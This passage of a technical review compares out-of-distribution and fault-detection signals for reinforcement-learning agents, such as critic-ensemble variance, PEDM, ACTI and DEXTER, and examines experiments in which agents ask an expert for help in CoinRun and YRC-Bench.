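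Danesh and colleagues raised Ant's mass to 5, 10 and 15 times its original value, but HalfCheetah's by only 5%, 10% and 15%. For each stage, they plotted the variance of the critics over 100 runs. On Ant with altered mass, their method kept normal runs below the threshold and OOD runs above it throughout, while several other ensemble methods separated the two only at some stages or not at all. They report no AUROCs or false-alarm rates for these results.

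The threshold is also unclear. The text sets it at the 5th percentile of the variances in normal runs and counts anything higher as OOD, which, taken literally, would flag 95% of normal runs. The caption of the main plot refers instead to a 95% confidence interval, so the intended threshold may be one that only about 5% of normal runs exceed.

Danesh and colleagues support the method by claiming that the variance of the critics exactly quantifies their squared prediction error. But their equation is the bias-variance decomposition, which also includes the squared error of the critics' average. The claim is true only if this second term is zero, that is, if the average is already correct in an environment the critics have not learned. A change in physics that makes the old values wrong increases this second term, which the variance does not include.

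According to a further proposition, any change in physics shifts the correct values by at least a certain amount, which the variance "will reliably detect". But the proof derives this minimum from an inequality that sets only a maximum. A change in the friction of a surface that the robot never touches, for example, would not affect the values at all. Even if the correct values change, the critics' disagreement grows only once the robot reaches states or actions on which they differ.

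High variance can still warn of a problem, but low variance is much weaker evidence that there is none. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that critics may agree by chance in regions that training never covered, and that they may all converge on the same biased estimate. Training the critics on altered physics should make such misleading agreement less likely under similar alterations. The experiments tested the kinds of change the critics had trained on, so they don't show how the variance responds to a fault that nobody anticipated.

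### Ensemble-like estimates from a single learner

Ensembles need several networks, which is expensive when the networks are large. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, propose a cheaper signal that resembles RND but includes uncertainty about later states. A fixed random network g assigns a number to every combination of state, action and policy. A second network u then learns values from an artificial reward,

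r = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. For this reward, g is itself the correct value function. If the data cover everything the policy will do, u can learn to match g. The signal is the squared difference (u − g)².

Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, where the episode ends after one more action, and γ is 0.7. Suppose also that g is 3 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The artificial reward in state 1 is then 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3. If the data include the policy's action in state 2, u learns the value 1 there and 2.3 + 0.7 × 1 = 3 in state 1, so both errors are zero. If the policy takes an action in state 2 that is missing from the data, u keeps its starting value there, say 5, and learns 2.3 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.8 in state 1. The squared error is 16 in state 2 and 7.84 in state 1. Ordinary RND would have an error near zero in state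 1, because the data include that state and action.

Zanger and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, this error equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained value networks. To illustrate this with real networks, they compared the error, averaged over 128 output heads of one model, with an ensemble of 128 networks. Both uncertainty estimates were highest early in a chain of states, where the policy still had many chances to choose an untried action.

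They also tested the method on grid tasks in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and must turn down tasks it cannot perform. It did as well as large ensembles with far less computation. Turning down a task is closer to what an operator needs than labelling a change in gravity, because the right answer depends on whether the agent would succeed. But because the new signal is equivalent to an ensemble's, it misses errors that all the members would share.

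### Whether the altered environment defeated the policy

Most of the experiments on altered environments give little evidence on whether an alarm would have preceded a failure. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used only alterations that made the agent fail. In CoinRun, every step in a new level counted as OOD, even if the policy completed the level. Sedlmeier and colleagues left open how entropy behaves when a policy can handle unfamiliar levels, though they say that distinguishing these from levels it cannot handle would be extremely valuable. Selby and Staley report how their signal varied with the background but not how well the agent played.

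Bykovets and colleagues checked by inspection that their Atari agents did badly in the advanced levels. However, the OOD images came from human players, who often move to parts of the screen that the agents seldom visit. Some of the measured uncertainty could therefore reflect how humans play instead of the difficulty of the level.

The 2020 study of value networks by Sedlmeier's team compared uncertainty with reward. As the grid became less like the original, the variance of the bootstrapped heads rose and the agent's reward fell. The same happened in LunarLander. With concrete dropout, the variance dropped sharply between the second and third shifts of the grid, although the reward was still falling. Each figure is an average over 30 runs, so the results show that the bootstrapped heads could rank whole environments by difficulty, but not whether the most uncertain runs within one environment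 were also the ones that failed.

Danesh and colleagues found a similar relationship on Ant. Over three rounds of training, the critics' variance on data from the target environment fell while the policy's reward there rose. They take this as evidence that low variance can be used to approve a policy for deployment. But each round also added heavier robots to the training data, which could have separately improved the policy and brought the critics into agreement. Separating the two effects would require comparing policies at the same stage of training to see whether those with lower variance earned more reward.

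## Experiments with faults injected during an episode

Experiments that alter a game from its first step can test whether a signal separates two environments, but not how soon an alarm would go off if a sensor failed halfway through a task. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built early benchmarks for changed dynamics and used errors in predicting later states as the signal. More recent studies start the fault partway through an episode, so they can also measure detection delay. Scoring is harder in these studies because many signals change during an episode even when nothing goes wrong.

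### Nine faults in LunarLander

For OOD-RL-Bench, released in July 2026, Mittag and colleagues trained one policy with DQN to land the craft in LunarLander. The policy receives eight readings: the craft's position and velocity (two numbers each), its tilt, its rate of turning, and whether each leg touches the ground. They fitted eight detectors to 30 clean runs of up to 500 steps. They then tested the detectors on nine faults, with 20 episodes per fault, and started each fault at step 166.

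Five of the faults change only the recorded observations, after the run ends. The policy acted on the correct readings, so the craft flew normally, and these tests can't show what the policy would do with bad readings. The other four faults change the game while the policy plays, which affects the craft's path.

Five of the detectors are familiar: Mahalanobis distance, kernel density estimation (KDE), autoencoder error, the transition error of PEDM, and disagreement within an ensemble of transition models. The other three use several steps at once:

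- Time-series features summarize a short window of readings by statistics such as their means, spreads and slopes. The score measures how unusual these statistics are.
- CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up deviations from normal. If a reading's deviation is normally 1.0 and rises to 1.3, and the detector tolerates an excess of 0.1, the total grows by 0.2 per step and reaches a threshold of 10 after 50 steps.
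- Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly the craft's path separates from the most similar stretch of a clean run.

### Comparing scores from the same timestep

Suppose a detector's score rises by 1 at every step of a clean run, and a fault begins at step 4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fault that has no effect on the score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
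| Fault that adds 0.5 to the score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Comparing steps 4–6 with steps 1–3 of the same episode gives an AUROC of 1 for both faults, even though the first fault had no effect. Comparing steps 4–6 with the same steps of the clean run gives 0.5 for the first fault and 0.67 (6 of 9 pairs) for the second.

This error can be large in practice. Lyapunov divergence had an average AUROC of 0.901 over the nine faults when Mittag and colleagues compared later steps with earlier ones, but 0.539 when they compared them with the same steps of a clean run. PEDM's average fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874. When the researchers labelled every step from 166 onwards in clean runs as faulty, Lyapunov divergence separated these imaginary faults from the earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.812. KDE's score tended to fall during clean runs, giving an AUROC of 0.376 on the imaginary faults,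 so comparing later steps with earlier ones would instead make KDE look worse than it is.

Drift can still affect the AUROC in the same-timestep comparison. In the table, the second fault raises every score by 0.5, yet the AUROC is only 0.67 because the calculation also compares step 4 of one run with step 6 of the other. If the detector first subtracted the normal score for each step, the AUROC would be 1.

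### Which signal led on which fault

All the figures below use the same-timestep comparison. The last column is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection.

| Fault | What happens | Best signal | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random noise in every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sensor dropout | Readings randomly become zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% |
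| Broken correlations | Some readings are in a shuffled order | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and vary more | KDE | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Delayed observations | Readings are up to ten steps old | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% |
| Stuck actuator | The craft intermittently repeats an earlier engine command | KDE | 0.919 | 51% |
| Scaled dynamics | Every change in the state is larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% |
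| Gradual drift | The same scaling grows over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% |
| Scaled dynamics for one action | The scaling applies only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% |

Detectors easily found corrupted readings, except for delays. PEDM scored highest on all three faults that directly scaled the dynamics, as expected of a signal that compares each action with its result. Disagreement between transition models did not score highest on any fault and averaged 0.720. Time-series features averaged 0.839, KDE 0.730 and Mahalanobis distance 0.649. CUSUM, which should suit lasting changes, averaged 0.495.

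KDE's lead on the stuck actuator is more surprising, because the fault affects how the craft responds to commands, and KDE uses only the craft's state. Mittag and colleagues explain that repeated wrong firings soon carry the craft into unusual states. KDE therefore detects the consequences of the fault, and an engineer could not tell from its score that an actuator had caused them. KDE's false-alarm rate of 51% is also far worse than its AUROC of 0.919 suggests.

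How hard a fault appears to detect depends on the strength the researchers chose. With scaled dynamics, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when each change in the state was 1.15 times its normal size, and 0.927 when it was 2.2 times. The table uses the stronger setting. The results come from one policy in one game, so another LunarLander policy could produce a different ranking.

### Two faults that were hard to detect

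On delayed observations, PEDM had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors, at 0.697. The delayed readings look normal on their own, so PEDM has to rely on mismatches between actions and movements. Time-series features raised an alarm earliest, after 73 steps on average, but their AUROC was near chance at 0.533, so most of those alarms probably had little to do with the delay.

The fault limited to one action is hard to detect for a different reason. The benchmark labels every step after the fault begins as faulty, including steps when the main engine is off and the craft moves normally. If the main engine fires on 27% of steps, a detector that ranks all of these above clean steps but is no better than chance on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.635. PEDM's AUROC of 0.636 is therefore compatible with good detection on the affected steps, although we can't confirm this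 from the published average. PEDM's alarm did not go off in any of the 20 episodes, which is a separate problem with its threshold.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The environments were LunarLander, the two-jointed arm Acrobot, the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, and a simplified version of Breakout. To make the runs more varied, policies sometimes took random actions during the tests, at a rate of 5% in the games with a short list of actions.

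The researchers chose the strength of each fault before running any detector, so they could not pick strengths that favoured their own method. For each pairing of a fault and an environment, they measured how much the fault changed the data and chose five strengths that produced about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect. They dropped a pairing if, for example, stronger settings had smaller effects. They kept 39 of the 54 pairings, but only four faults were kept in all six environments: sensor noise, sensor dropout, regime switches and stuck actuators. The main results are averages over these four.

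| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay (steps) | Scoring time per step (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 |
| Single transition model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 | 14.4 |
| Transition-model disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 | 2.9 |
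| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| KDE | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 | 38 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 | 14.7 |

Three of these four faults corrupt the recorded readings, and only the stuck actuator affects how the robot moves, so the ranking mostly reflects how well the methods detect sensor faults. The averages also exclude the faults on which PEDM led in July and the two hardest faults, so ACTI's 0.958 is not comparable with PEDM's 0.874 in the earlier study.

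A single ordinary transition model did almost as well as PEDM's five probabilistic networks and took about 1/350 of the time to score a step. It also did better than ensemble disagreement in all six environments, which agrees with Haider and colleagues' finding that transition error is the better signal.

The scoring times matter if a detector must keep up with a robot. A controller that acts 100 times a second has 10,000 µs per step, enough for PEDM but not for DEXTER, which calculates hundreds of statistics for each reading. Mittag and colleagues timed the detectors on complete saved runs, so scoring one step at a time might be slower.

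### How ACTI works

ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility) compares the forward and reverse transition models described earlier. Both also receive the action, and both treat their prediction errors as Gaussian, which gives a log likelihood for the observed transition. The score takes three steps:

1. Subtract the reverse log likelihood from the forward one. Call the result i_t.
2. Compute z_t = |i_t − μ(t)|/σ(t), where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of i at the same timestep of clean runs.
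3. Average z over the last 20 steps.

The absolute value is needed because a fault can raise or lower i_t. On Breakout, the AUROC was 0.491 for the signed difference, 0.548 for its negative, and 0.922 for the absolute deviation.

Mittag and colleagues hoped the subtraction in the first step would cancel difficulties that the two models share. Suppose Humanoid's foot lands at step 100 of every run, and both log likelihoods fall from −2 to −8 there. The difference stays at 0. But a forward model alone would do just as well after the second step, because μ(100), the average at that timestep, would also be −8. The reverse model could still help if the foot landed at a different time in each run, because the average at a fixed timestep wouldn't match the drop in each run.

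To test this, the researchers built ACTI-Forward, which has the same forward model, clean-run comparison and averaging but no reverse model. ACTI's AUROC was 0.002 lower than ACTI-Forward's, with a 95% interval from 0.004 lower to 0.001 higher. ACTI-Forward also raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner on average. A version with only the reverse model did about as well. The researchers suggest another reason besides the overlap with the second step, which is that the two models make similar errors because they learn from the same transitions. The researchers recommend ACTI-Forward.

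Averaging contributed much more. If a fault raises the mean score by 1 and single-step scores have a standard deviation of 2, the AUROC for a single step is 0.64. Averaging 20 independent steps would raise it to 0.94. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the real gain was smaller. At the middle fault strength, AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.969, and the average delay grew from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. These faults lasted until the end of the episode; a fault lasting a single step would affect only one of the 20 scores being averaged.

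Comparing with the same timestep of clean runs added 0.009, and including the action added 0.010. In an earlier trial with one policy, scored against earlier steps of the same episode, including the action had added 0.09. Most of that apparent benefit disappeared with ten policies and the better comparison with clean runs. The remaining benefit may be small because the policies were nearly deterministic, so the action was mostly predictable from the state.

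PEDM neither averages its score nor corrects it for the timestep. ACTI's lead of 0.041 over PEDM is about as large as the gain from averaging alone, so PEDM might catch up if its score were processed the same way. The lead was largest for the weakest faults (0.923 against 0.827), where averaging out noise should help most. For the strongest faults, the transition-model detectors performed almost equally well.

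The study also reports results for the faults that qualified in only some environments. With delayed observations in LunarLander, PEDM scored highest at 0.733, followed by ACTI at about 0.68 and a version of ACTI without actions at 0.517, which is near chance. This order supports the idea that a delay shows up mainly as a mismatch between actions and movements. On Breakout, however, the version without actions scored 0.662, close to ACTI's 0.680.

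The fault limited to one action, which in this study made movements smaller instead of larger, produced a similar split. On Acrobot, no detector exceeded 0.645. On Breakout, ACTI reached 0.894 and PEDM only 0.600. But the version without actions did as well as ACTI, at 0.897, and its success can't come from linking the fault to the action.

### Two density signals and the number of readings

Mahalanobis distance and KDE both rank states by an estimate of their density, yet on Humanoid their AUROCs were 0.959 and 0.666. The gap reversed in the environments with few readings:

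| Environment | Numbers in the state | Mahalanobis distance | KDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 0.645 | 0.696 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 0.753 | 0.816 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.890 | 0.769 |
| Ant | 27 | 0.916 | 0.652 |
| Humanoid | 45 | 0.959 | 0.666 |
| Breakout | 128 | 0.797 | 0.693 |

One likely reason KDE works less well in many dimensions is that it needs wide bumps there, which blur the correlations between readings. For readings with a variance of 1, a common rule sets the bump width to n^(−1/(d+4)), where n is the number of training points and d the number of readings. With 10,000 points, the width is 0.46 for eight readings and 0.83 for 45.

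Bumps of width h effectively add h² to the variance of the data in every direction. Take two joint angles with a correlation of 0.9, as in the earlier Mahalanobis example, and consider how much they contribute to the score when they move together, at (1, 1), and when they move apart, at (1, −1):

| Score | Together | Apart |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.05 | 20 |
| KDE with 8 readings | 0.95 | 6.3 |
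| KDE with 45 readings | 0.77 | 2.5 |

The KDE scores are on the same scale as the Mahalanobis distance and are averages over possible training sets. If the other 43 readings are independent, they make the Mahalanobis score vary by about 9 from one state to the next, so its increase of 19 stands out. They also make the KDE score vary by about 5.5, which hides its increase of 1.8.

The noise and dropout faults in the study affect each sensor separately and so break the correlations between joints. A single Gaussian can describe these correlations with only 45 means and 1,035 variances and covariances. KDE's poor result on Humanoid is evidence against using a flexible density estimate with too little data for so many readings. It is only weak evidence against density as a signal, since the Mahalanobis distance is a density signal too. KDE's flexibility was an advantage on LunarLander and Acrobot,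 where a few thousand points cover the space better.

### Why PEDM's delays differed

PEDM's average delay fell from 271.9 steps in July to 12.5 in November, when its threshold was lower but other conditions also differed:

| | July | November |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for PEDM | Highest score on held-out clean data | 95th percentile of clean scores |
| Environments | LunarLander | Six, including LunarLander |
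| Faults | Nine | Four of the same nine |
| Policies | One | Ten per environment |
| Longest possible delay (steps) | 334 | About 333 or 667 |

The easier set of faults alone cannot explain the difference, because in the July study PEDM's average delay was at least 115 steps on each of the nine faults, including the four that both studies share. The other environments or the fault strengths could have contributed, but the threshold is the most obvious cause. If the held-out data had 3,000 independent steps, a threshold at their highest score would flag about one new normal step in 3,000, whereas a threshold at the 95th percentile flags one in 20.

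In the July study, the same effect appears within a single fault, scaled dynamics. PEDM ranked faulty steps slightly better than time-series features (0.927 against 0.899), but it took 297 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 27 for the time-series features. Most of the other detectors in that study had thresholds set at a high percentile of clean scores, so the delays reflect two different rules for setting thresholds as well as the quality of the signals.

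### DEXTER and noise that is correlated over time

A smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors for many frames in a row, but most tests add noise that is independent at each step. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) therefore trained policies with independent noise, then switched to noise correlated over time at a random moment in each test episode. In their illustration, each noise value is 0.95 times the previous one plus a new random number. A second version uses the value from two steps earlier. They intended to change only the noise's pattern, not its overall size.

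They ran three kinds of test. The simplest replaces the agent's observation with pure noise. The second adds noise to the observations, and the third adds it to the state itself, which changes the dynamics.

Their detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each reading and computes 794 statistics from them. Each reading has its own isolation forest, which uses these statistics to score it. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each point is alone, and unusual points tend to need fewer splits. DEXTER's overall score is the average of the scores for all readings.

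| Where the noise appears | DEXTER, average AUROC | PEDM, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The observation is only noise | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Added to observations | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Added to the state | 0.70 | 0.57 |

PEDM fails the first test because correlated noise of the same size doesn't change the distribution of its prediction errors. During training, the next value is independent of the current one, so the best prediction is always the same Gaussian centred on 0. At any single step, this noise has the same distribution as the training noise, so the AUROC is 0.5. A detector has to use several steps together to find the change.

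Results were different for ordinary faults. On severe changes to CartPole, such as an added force or a heavier body, PEDM reached 0.90 to 1.00 and DEXTER only 0.55 to 0.71. On minor versions of the same changes, DEXTER was ahead in four of five cases. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute DEXTER's lower scores on severe faults to its need for a window of data, but the window is equally long for minor faults, so it doesn't explain why DEXTER did worse as the faults became stronger. They suggest combining the two detectors.

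These numbers are less reliable than the later ones for two reasons. First, the researchers compared steps after the change with earlier steps of the same episode, so drift during the episode could raise or lower a detector's AUROC. Second, they reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a signal that falls when it should rise, with an AUROC of 0.3, would appear as 0.7. Such a signal would not help an operator who sets an alarm for high scores, and an operator who doesn't know the fault in advance can't tell whether to watch for high or low scores.

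They also built an alarm that adds up DEXTER's scores over time with CUSUM, and set its threshold so that about 1% of clean episodes would trigger it. When the observation was only noise, the alarm took 20 steps to go off for one-step correlation and 28 for two-step correlation. A CUSUM alarm based on PEDM did not go off within the 200-step limit. These results don't have the ambiguity of the reported AUROCs, because the alarm responds only to rising scores.

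*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 794 statistics with two. The first is the average of the last ten values. The second measures how similar the latest value is to the nine before it, and falls as the sum of squared differences between them rises. DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 of the 24 tests that added noise to observations or states in CartPole and Reacher (a simulated arm), and the same AUROC in one. It took about 2 seconds to train, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. But it usually had a lower AUROC than DEXTER on minor and severe changes to Reacher's physics and actions.

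Aljaafari and colleagues did not know why two statistics that seem unrelated to time could detect correlation over time. A calculation for pure noise with a standard deviation of 1 suggests an answer:

| Noise | Standard deviation of the ten-step average | Expected sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.32 | 18 |
| Correlated with the previous step | 0.92 | 3.9 |

Correlated errors cancel less in an average than independent ones, so the average tends to be further from zero. Correlated values also stay closer to the latest one, so the squared differences are smaller. Both statistics therefore change with correlation, though neither measures it explicitly. The effect would be weaker when noise is only part of a reading.

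Neither 2026 study by Mittag's team includes noise correlated over time. On the four faults in the November comparison, DEXTER (0.905) and PEDM (0.917) scored similarly, but DEXTER took almost four times as long as PEDM to raise an alarm. The argument for using DEXTER or its simpler successor depends on how they handle correlated noise, and nobody has yet tested that with the same-timestep comparison.

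### Signals missing from the two 2026 studies

Neither of the 2026 studies tests policy entropy, value estimates or the spread of values across an ensemble, so they cannot show whether density is a better or worse signal than entropy or value uncertainty. All their detectors use recorded observations and actions, and their "ensemble disagreement" refers only to predictions of the next state.

Prashant and colleagues made a partial comparison, testing PEDM and DEXTER alongside the dropout signal from Sedlmeier's team and a similar signal based on DropConnect. They changed physical properties such as gravity, mass or wind for whole episodes, so the test doesn't show how a signal responds when a fault begins.

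| Environment | PEDM | DEXTER | Dropout | DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.632 | 0.581 | 0.583 | 0.548 |
| Ant | 0.853 | 0.512 | 0.376 | 0.641 |
| Pendulum | 0.700 | 0.579 | 0.614 | 0.625 |
| CartPole | 0.647 | 0.633 | 0.669 | 0.750 |

PEDM led in three of the four environments, but both dropout-type signals beat it on CartPole. All the scores on LunarLander are low, perhaps because the researchers drew the new values from ranges that include the original ones. For example, gravity was −10 in training and between −0.1 and −12 in the altered episodes, so some of those episodes would have been almost normal. The comparison leaves out policy entropy and input density, and dropout is a weaker form of value uncertainty than the bootstrapped ensembles that did well in experiments by Sedlmeier's team.

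## Experiments in which the signal decides when an agent asks for help

The experiments so far score a signal by whether it rises after a change. Another design uses the signal to decide when an agent gets help, then measures how much reward the agent earns. It needs a trained agent, an expert that performs well under the altered conditions, and a threshold for the signal. The expert is usually a second trained policy, because a human would be too slow and expensive for thousands of runs. At each step, the agent computes its signal, and the expert chooses the action if the signal is on the side of the threshold that indicates uncertainty. Otherwise the agent chooses. More help from a good expert usually means more reward, so a fair comparison between signals has to hold the amount of help constant or penalize it.

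### Detecting a change and asking at the right time

Suppose a game level takes 50 steps and contains a coin on a ledge. The agent will jump over the coin unless the expert acts on at least one of the five steps before the ledge. Three rules for asking would do as follows:

| When the agent asks | Share of steps with help | Chance of getting the coin |
|---|---|---|
| On the five steps before the ledge | 10% | 100% |
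| At random, with probability 0.2 per step | 20% | 67% |
| On the last ten steps of the level | 20% | 0% |

In an altered level, an OOD test counts all 50 steps as OOD. Asking at random and asking at the end score the same on this test, since both flag 20% of the steps, and asking before the ledge scores worst. The three rank differently by reward, and asking at random, which has an AUROC of 0.5 in any OOD test, earns far more than asking at the end.

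Reward also depends on how good the expert is and how long it stays in control. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) separates the choice of which runs get help from the choice of when the expert takes over. Once the expert takes over, it finishes the run, and the policy later trains on a fixed number of the expert's actions. The paper compares timing rules by the policy's success rate after this training, so a takeover can be valuable even if it comes too late to save the run.

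### An agent that runs past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. An agent can therefore do equally well in training by learning to seek the coin or to run right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but applies them to a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through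 it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

Such an agent still collects many coins by accident, because they lie in its path. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels. Rewards in these experiments therefore start well above zero even without help.

More varied training largely removes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level. But engineers can only vary what they think of varying, so a signal that warned of the cases they missed would be useful.

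### Signals that fired at the wall

Trinh and colleagues tested this on an agent trained with PPO on ordinary levels. Their expert was a second PPO agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. They ran the first agent, with the expert available to help, on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Collecting the coin earned 10, and any other ending earned 0.

The experiments began with five signals based on the agent's action probabilities: the maximum probability, the maximum logit, the entropy, and the probability and logit of the action the agent drew. The last two can trigger a request for help in a familiar state because the agent happened to draw an unlikely action.

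With each of the five signals, the agent earned more reward than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the rewards did not differ significantly between signals. But the agent asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin in the middle of the level.

An agent that asks for help at the wall can still earn some reward if the expert can lead it back. This is inefficient because the expert controls only the steps on which the agent asks, so the agent can run right again as soon as the signal drops.

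Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin. This fits poorly with their later conclusion that the agent's features do not represent the coin. A simpler explanation is that the position is unfamiliar. In training, the coin lay next to the wall and the level ended when the agent touched the coin, so the agent had little or no experience of standing at the wall.

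The thresholds offer another clue. The researchers set them at percentiles of each signal in ordinary levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile would trigger help on 20% of ordinary steps. On levels with moved coins, it triggered help on very nearly 20% of steps too, and the same was true of the other percentiles. A signal whose detection rate equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold has an AUROC of 0.5. By the usual OOD test, then, these signals would have looked almost useless, although the help they triggered did raise the reward. (The expert's actions also changed which states the agent reached, so this is only an approximate comparison.)

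### Deep SVDD and asking at random

The team next tried Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from a centre fitted to normal data. A version that used the raw images barely outperformed the action-probability signals, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. A version that used the features in the agent's penultimate layer was clearly better, and it asked for help throughout the level instead of only at the end. However, the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

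They then compared all these methods with an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. Random asking significantly outperformed the five action-probability signals and did about as well as Deep SVDD. It spreads requests over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin. Deep SVDD may have done well for the same reason, since its requests were also spread out and unrelated to the coin.

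All seven signals improved on giving the agent no help, but none had a clear advantage over the random baseline, which ignores the input. The results come from one trained agent and one expert, so the margins could differ for another pair.

### Policies trained to ask in the altered game

Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the levels with moved coins to find out how much better a rule for asking could be. At every step, each policy chose between the agent's action and the expert's. One received the raw image and the other only the features from the agent's penultimate layer. An engineer could not normally train such policies, because training them requires access to the altered conditions and the expert in advance.

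Both earned far more than any of the other methods, and more than the expert playing alone. They asked for help at different times:

| Input to the policy | Help sought with the coin present | Help sought with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Every level has a coin, so "present" presumably means in the image. The policy given raw images asked for help only when the coin was in the image. The policy given the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could choose the best jump. Many coins lay on ledges, so this was a good strategy even for a policy that could not tell where the coin was. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's features do not capture the coin, and that this limits any method that relies on them.

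### Nineteen environments and a charge for help

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, by Danesh and colleagues, extends the comparison to 19 environments in a benchmark called YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"). Three are small grid worlds, eleven are video games and five are tasks for a simulated robot arm. In most of them, the altered version is harder or larger than the training task, while the altered robot-arm tasks have new shapes and colours.

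The benchmark lets the amount of help vary and subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for each step of help. The penalty is α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert gets a total reward of 10 in a typical run of 50 steps, or 0.2 per step. With α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 per step of help, so an agent that gets a reward of 10 with 20 steps of help scores 8. With α = 1, an agent that always asks for help scores about 0. The final score is the area under the curve of average reward against α, estimated from six values of α.

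The agent also needs a threshold before it meets the expert or the altered environment. Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds by simulating requests for help in the training environment, with the fully trained agent as the expert and a less trained copy as the agent that needed help. They excluded environments in which they could not match the copy's performance closely enough to that of the fully trained agent on the altered task.

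In total they evaluated more than 2,600 policies from 23 methods:

- three fixed rules (always ask, never ask, or flip a fair coin at each step);
- random asking with a tuned probability;
- five action-probability signals, including margin and energy;
- seven versions of Deep SVDD, with every combination of the raw observation, the agent's features and its action probabilities as input;
- seven policies trained in the altered environment with the expert, using the same combinations of inputs, to estimate the best achievable score.

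No method had the best score in more than three environments, partly because many of the methods were similar. Five related signals can split the wins that one of them would otherwise have had. Asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Methods tuned by rehearsal did best in 14 of the 19 environments, and a fixed rule did best in the other five.

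In DoorKey, an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Using the maximum logit to decide when to ask for help worked as well there as policies trained in the altered environment. Action-probability signals also matched such policies in the climbing game Climber. On the robot tasks, every method fell well short of them.

### Why the two studies rank the signals differently

In the CoinRun study, Deep SVDD on features did better than the action-probability signals. In YRC-Bench, the action-probability signals significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

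The most likely reason is that the agents fail in different ways. YRC-Bench also includes CoinRun, but it changes the levels from easy to hard instead of moving the coin. An agent that has learned the right goal but lacks skill may well be unsure which action to take at a difficult jump, where help is useful, while an agent that has learned to run to the right has no reason to be unsure as it passes a coin. Danesh and colleagues similarly suggest that simple signals often suffice when a shift mainly affects the agent's behaviour and not the environment's appearance.

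The benchmark may also have put Deep SVDD at a disadvantage. The researchers ran it with a software library's default settings. For the action-probability signals, they tried thresholds at every tenth percentile of the scores, but for Deep SVDD they spaced the thresholds evenly between the lowest and highest score. If scores run from 0 to 100 and 95% of them are below 10, thresholds at 0, 10, 20 and so on let the agent ask for help either on every ordinary step or on at most 5% of them.

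The paper also describes the detector inconsistently. In the main text, the agent asks for help when an input is far from the centre, but in the appendix it asks when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which would mean asking on the most normal inputs. This may be a wording error, but if the code followed the appendix, the comparison would provide little evidence about Deep SVDD.

The comparison also averages over each method's variants, so Deep SVDD's result includes input combinations that an engineer might have rejected. Given these limitations, 10 wins out of 19 is weak evidence that action probabilities are generally the better signal.

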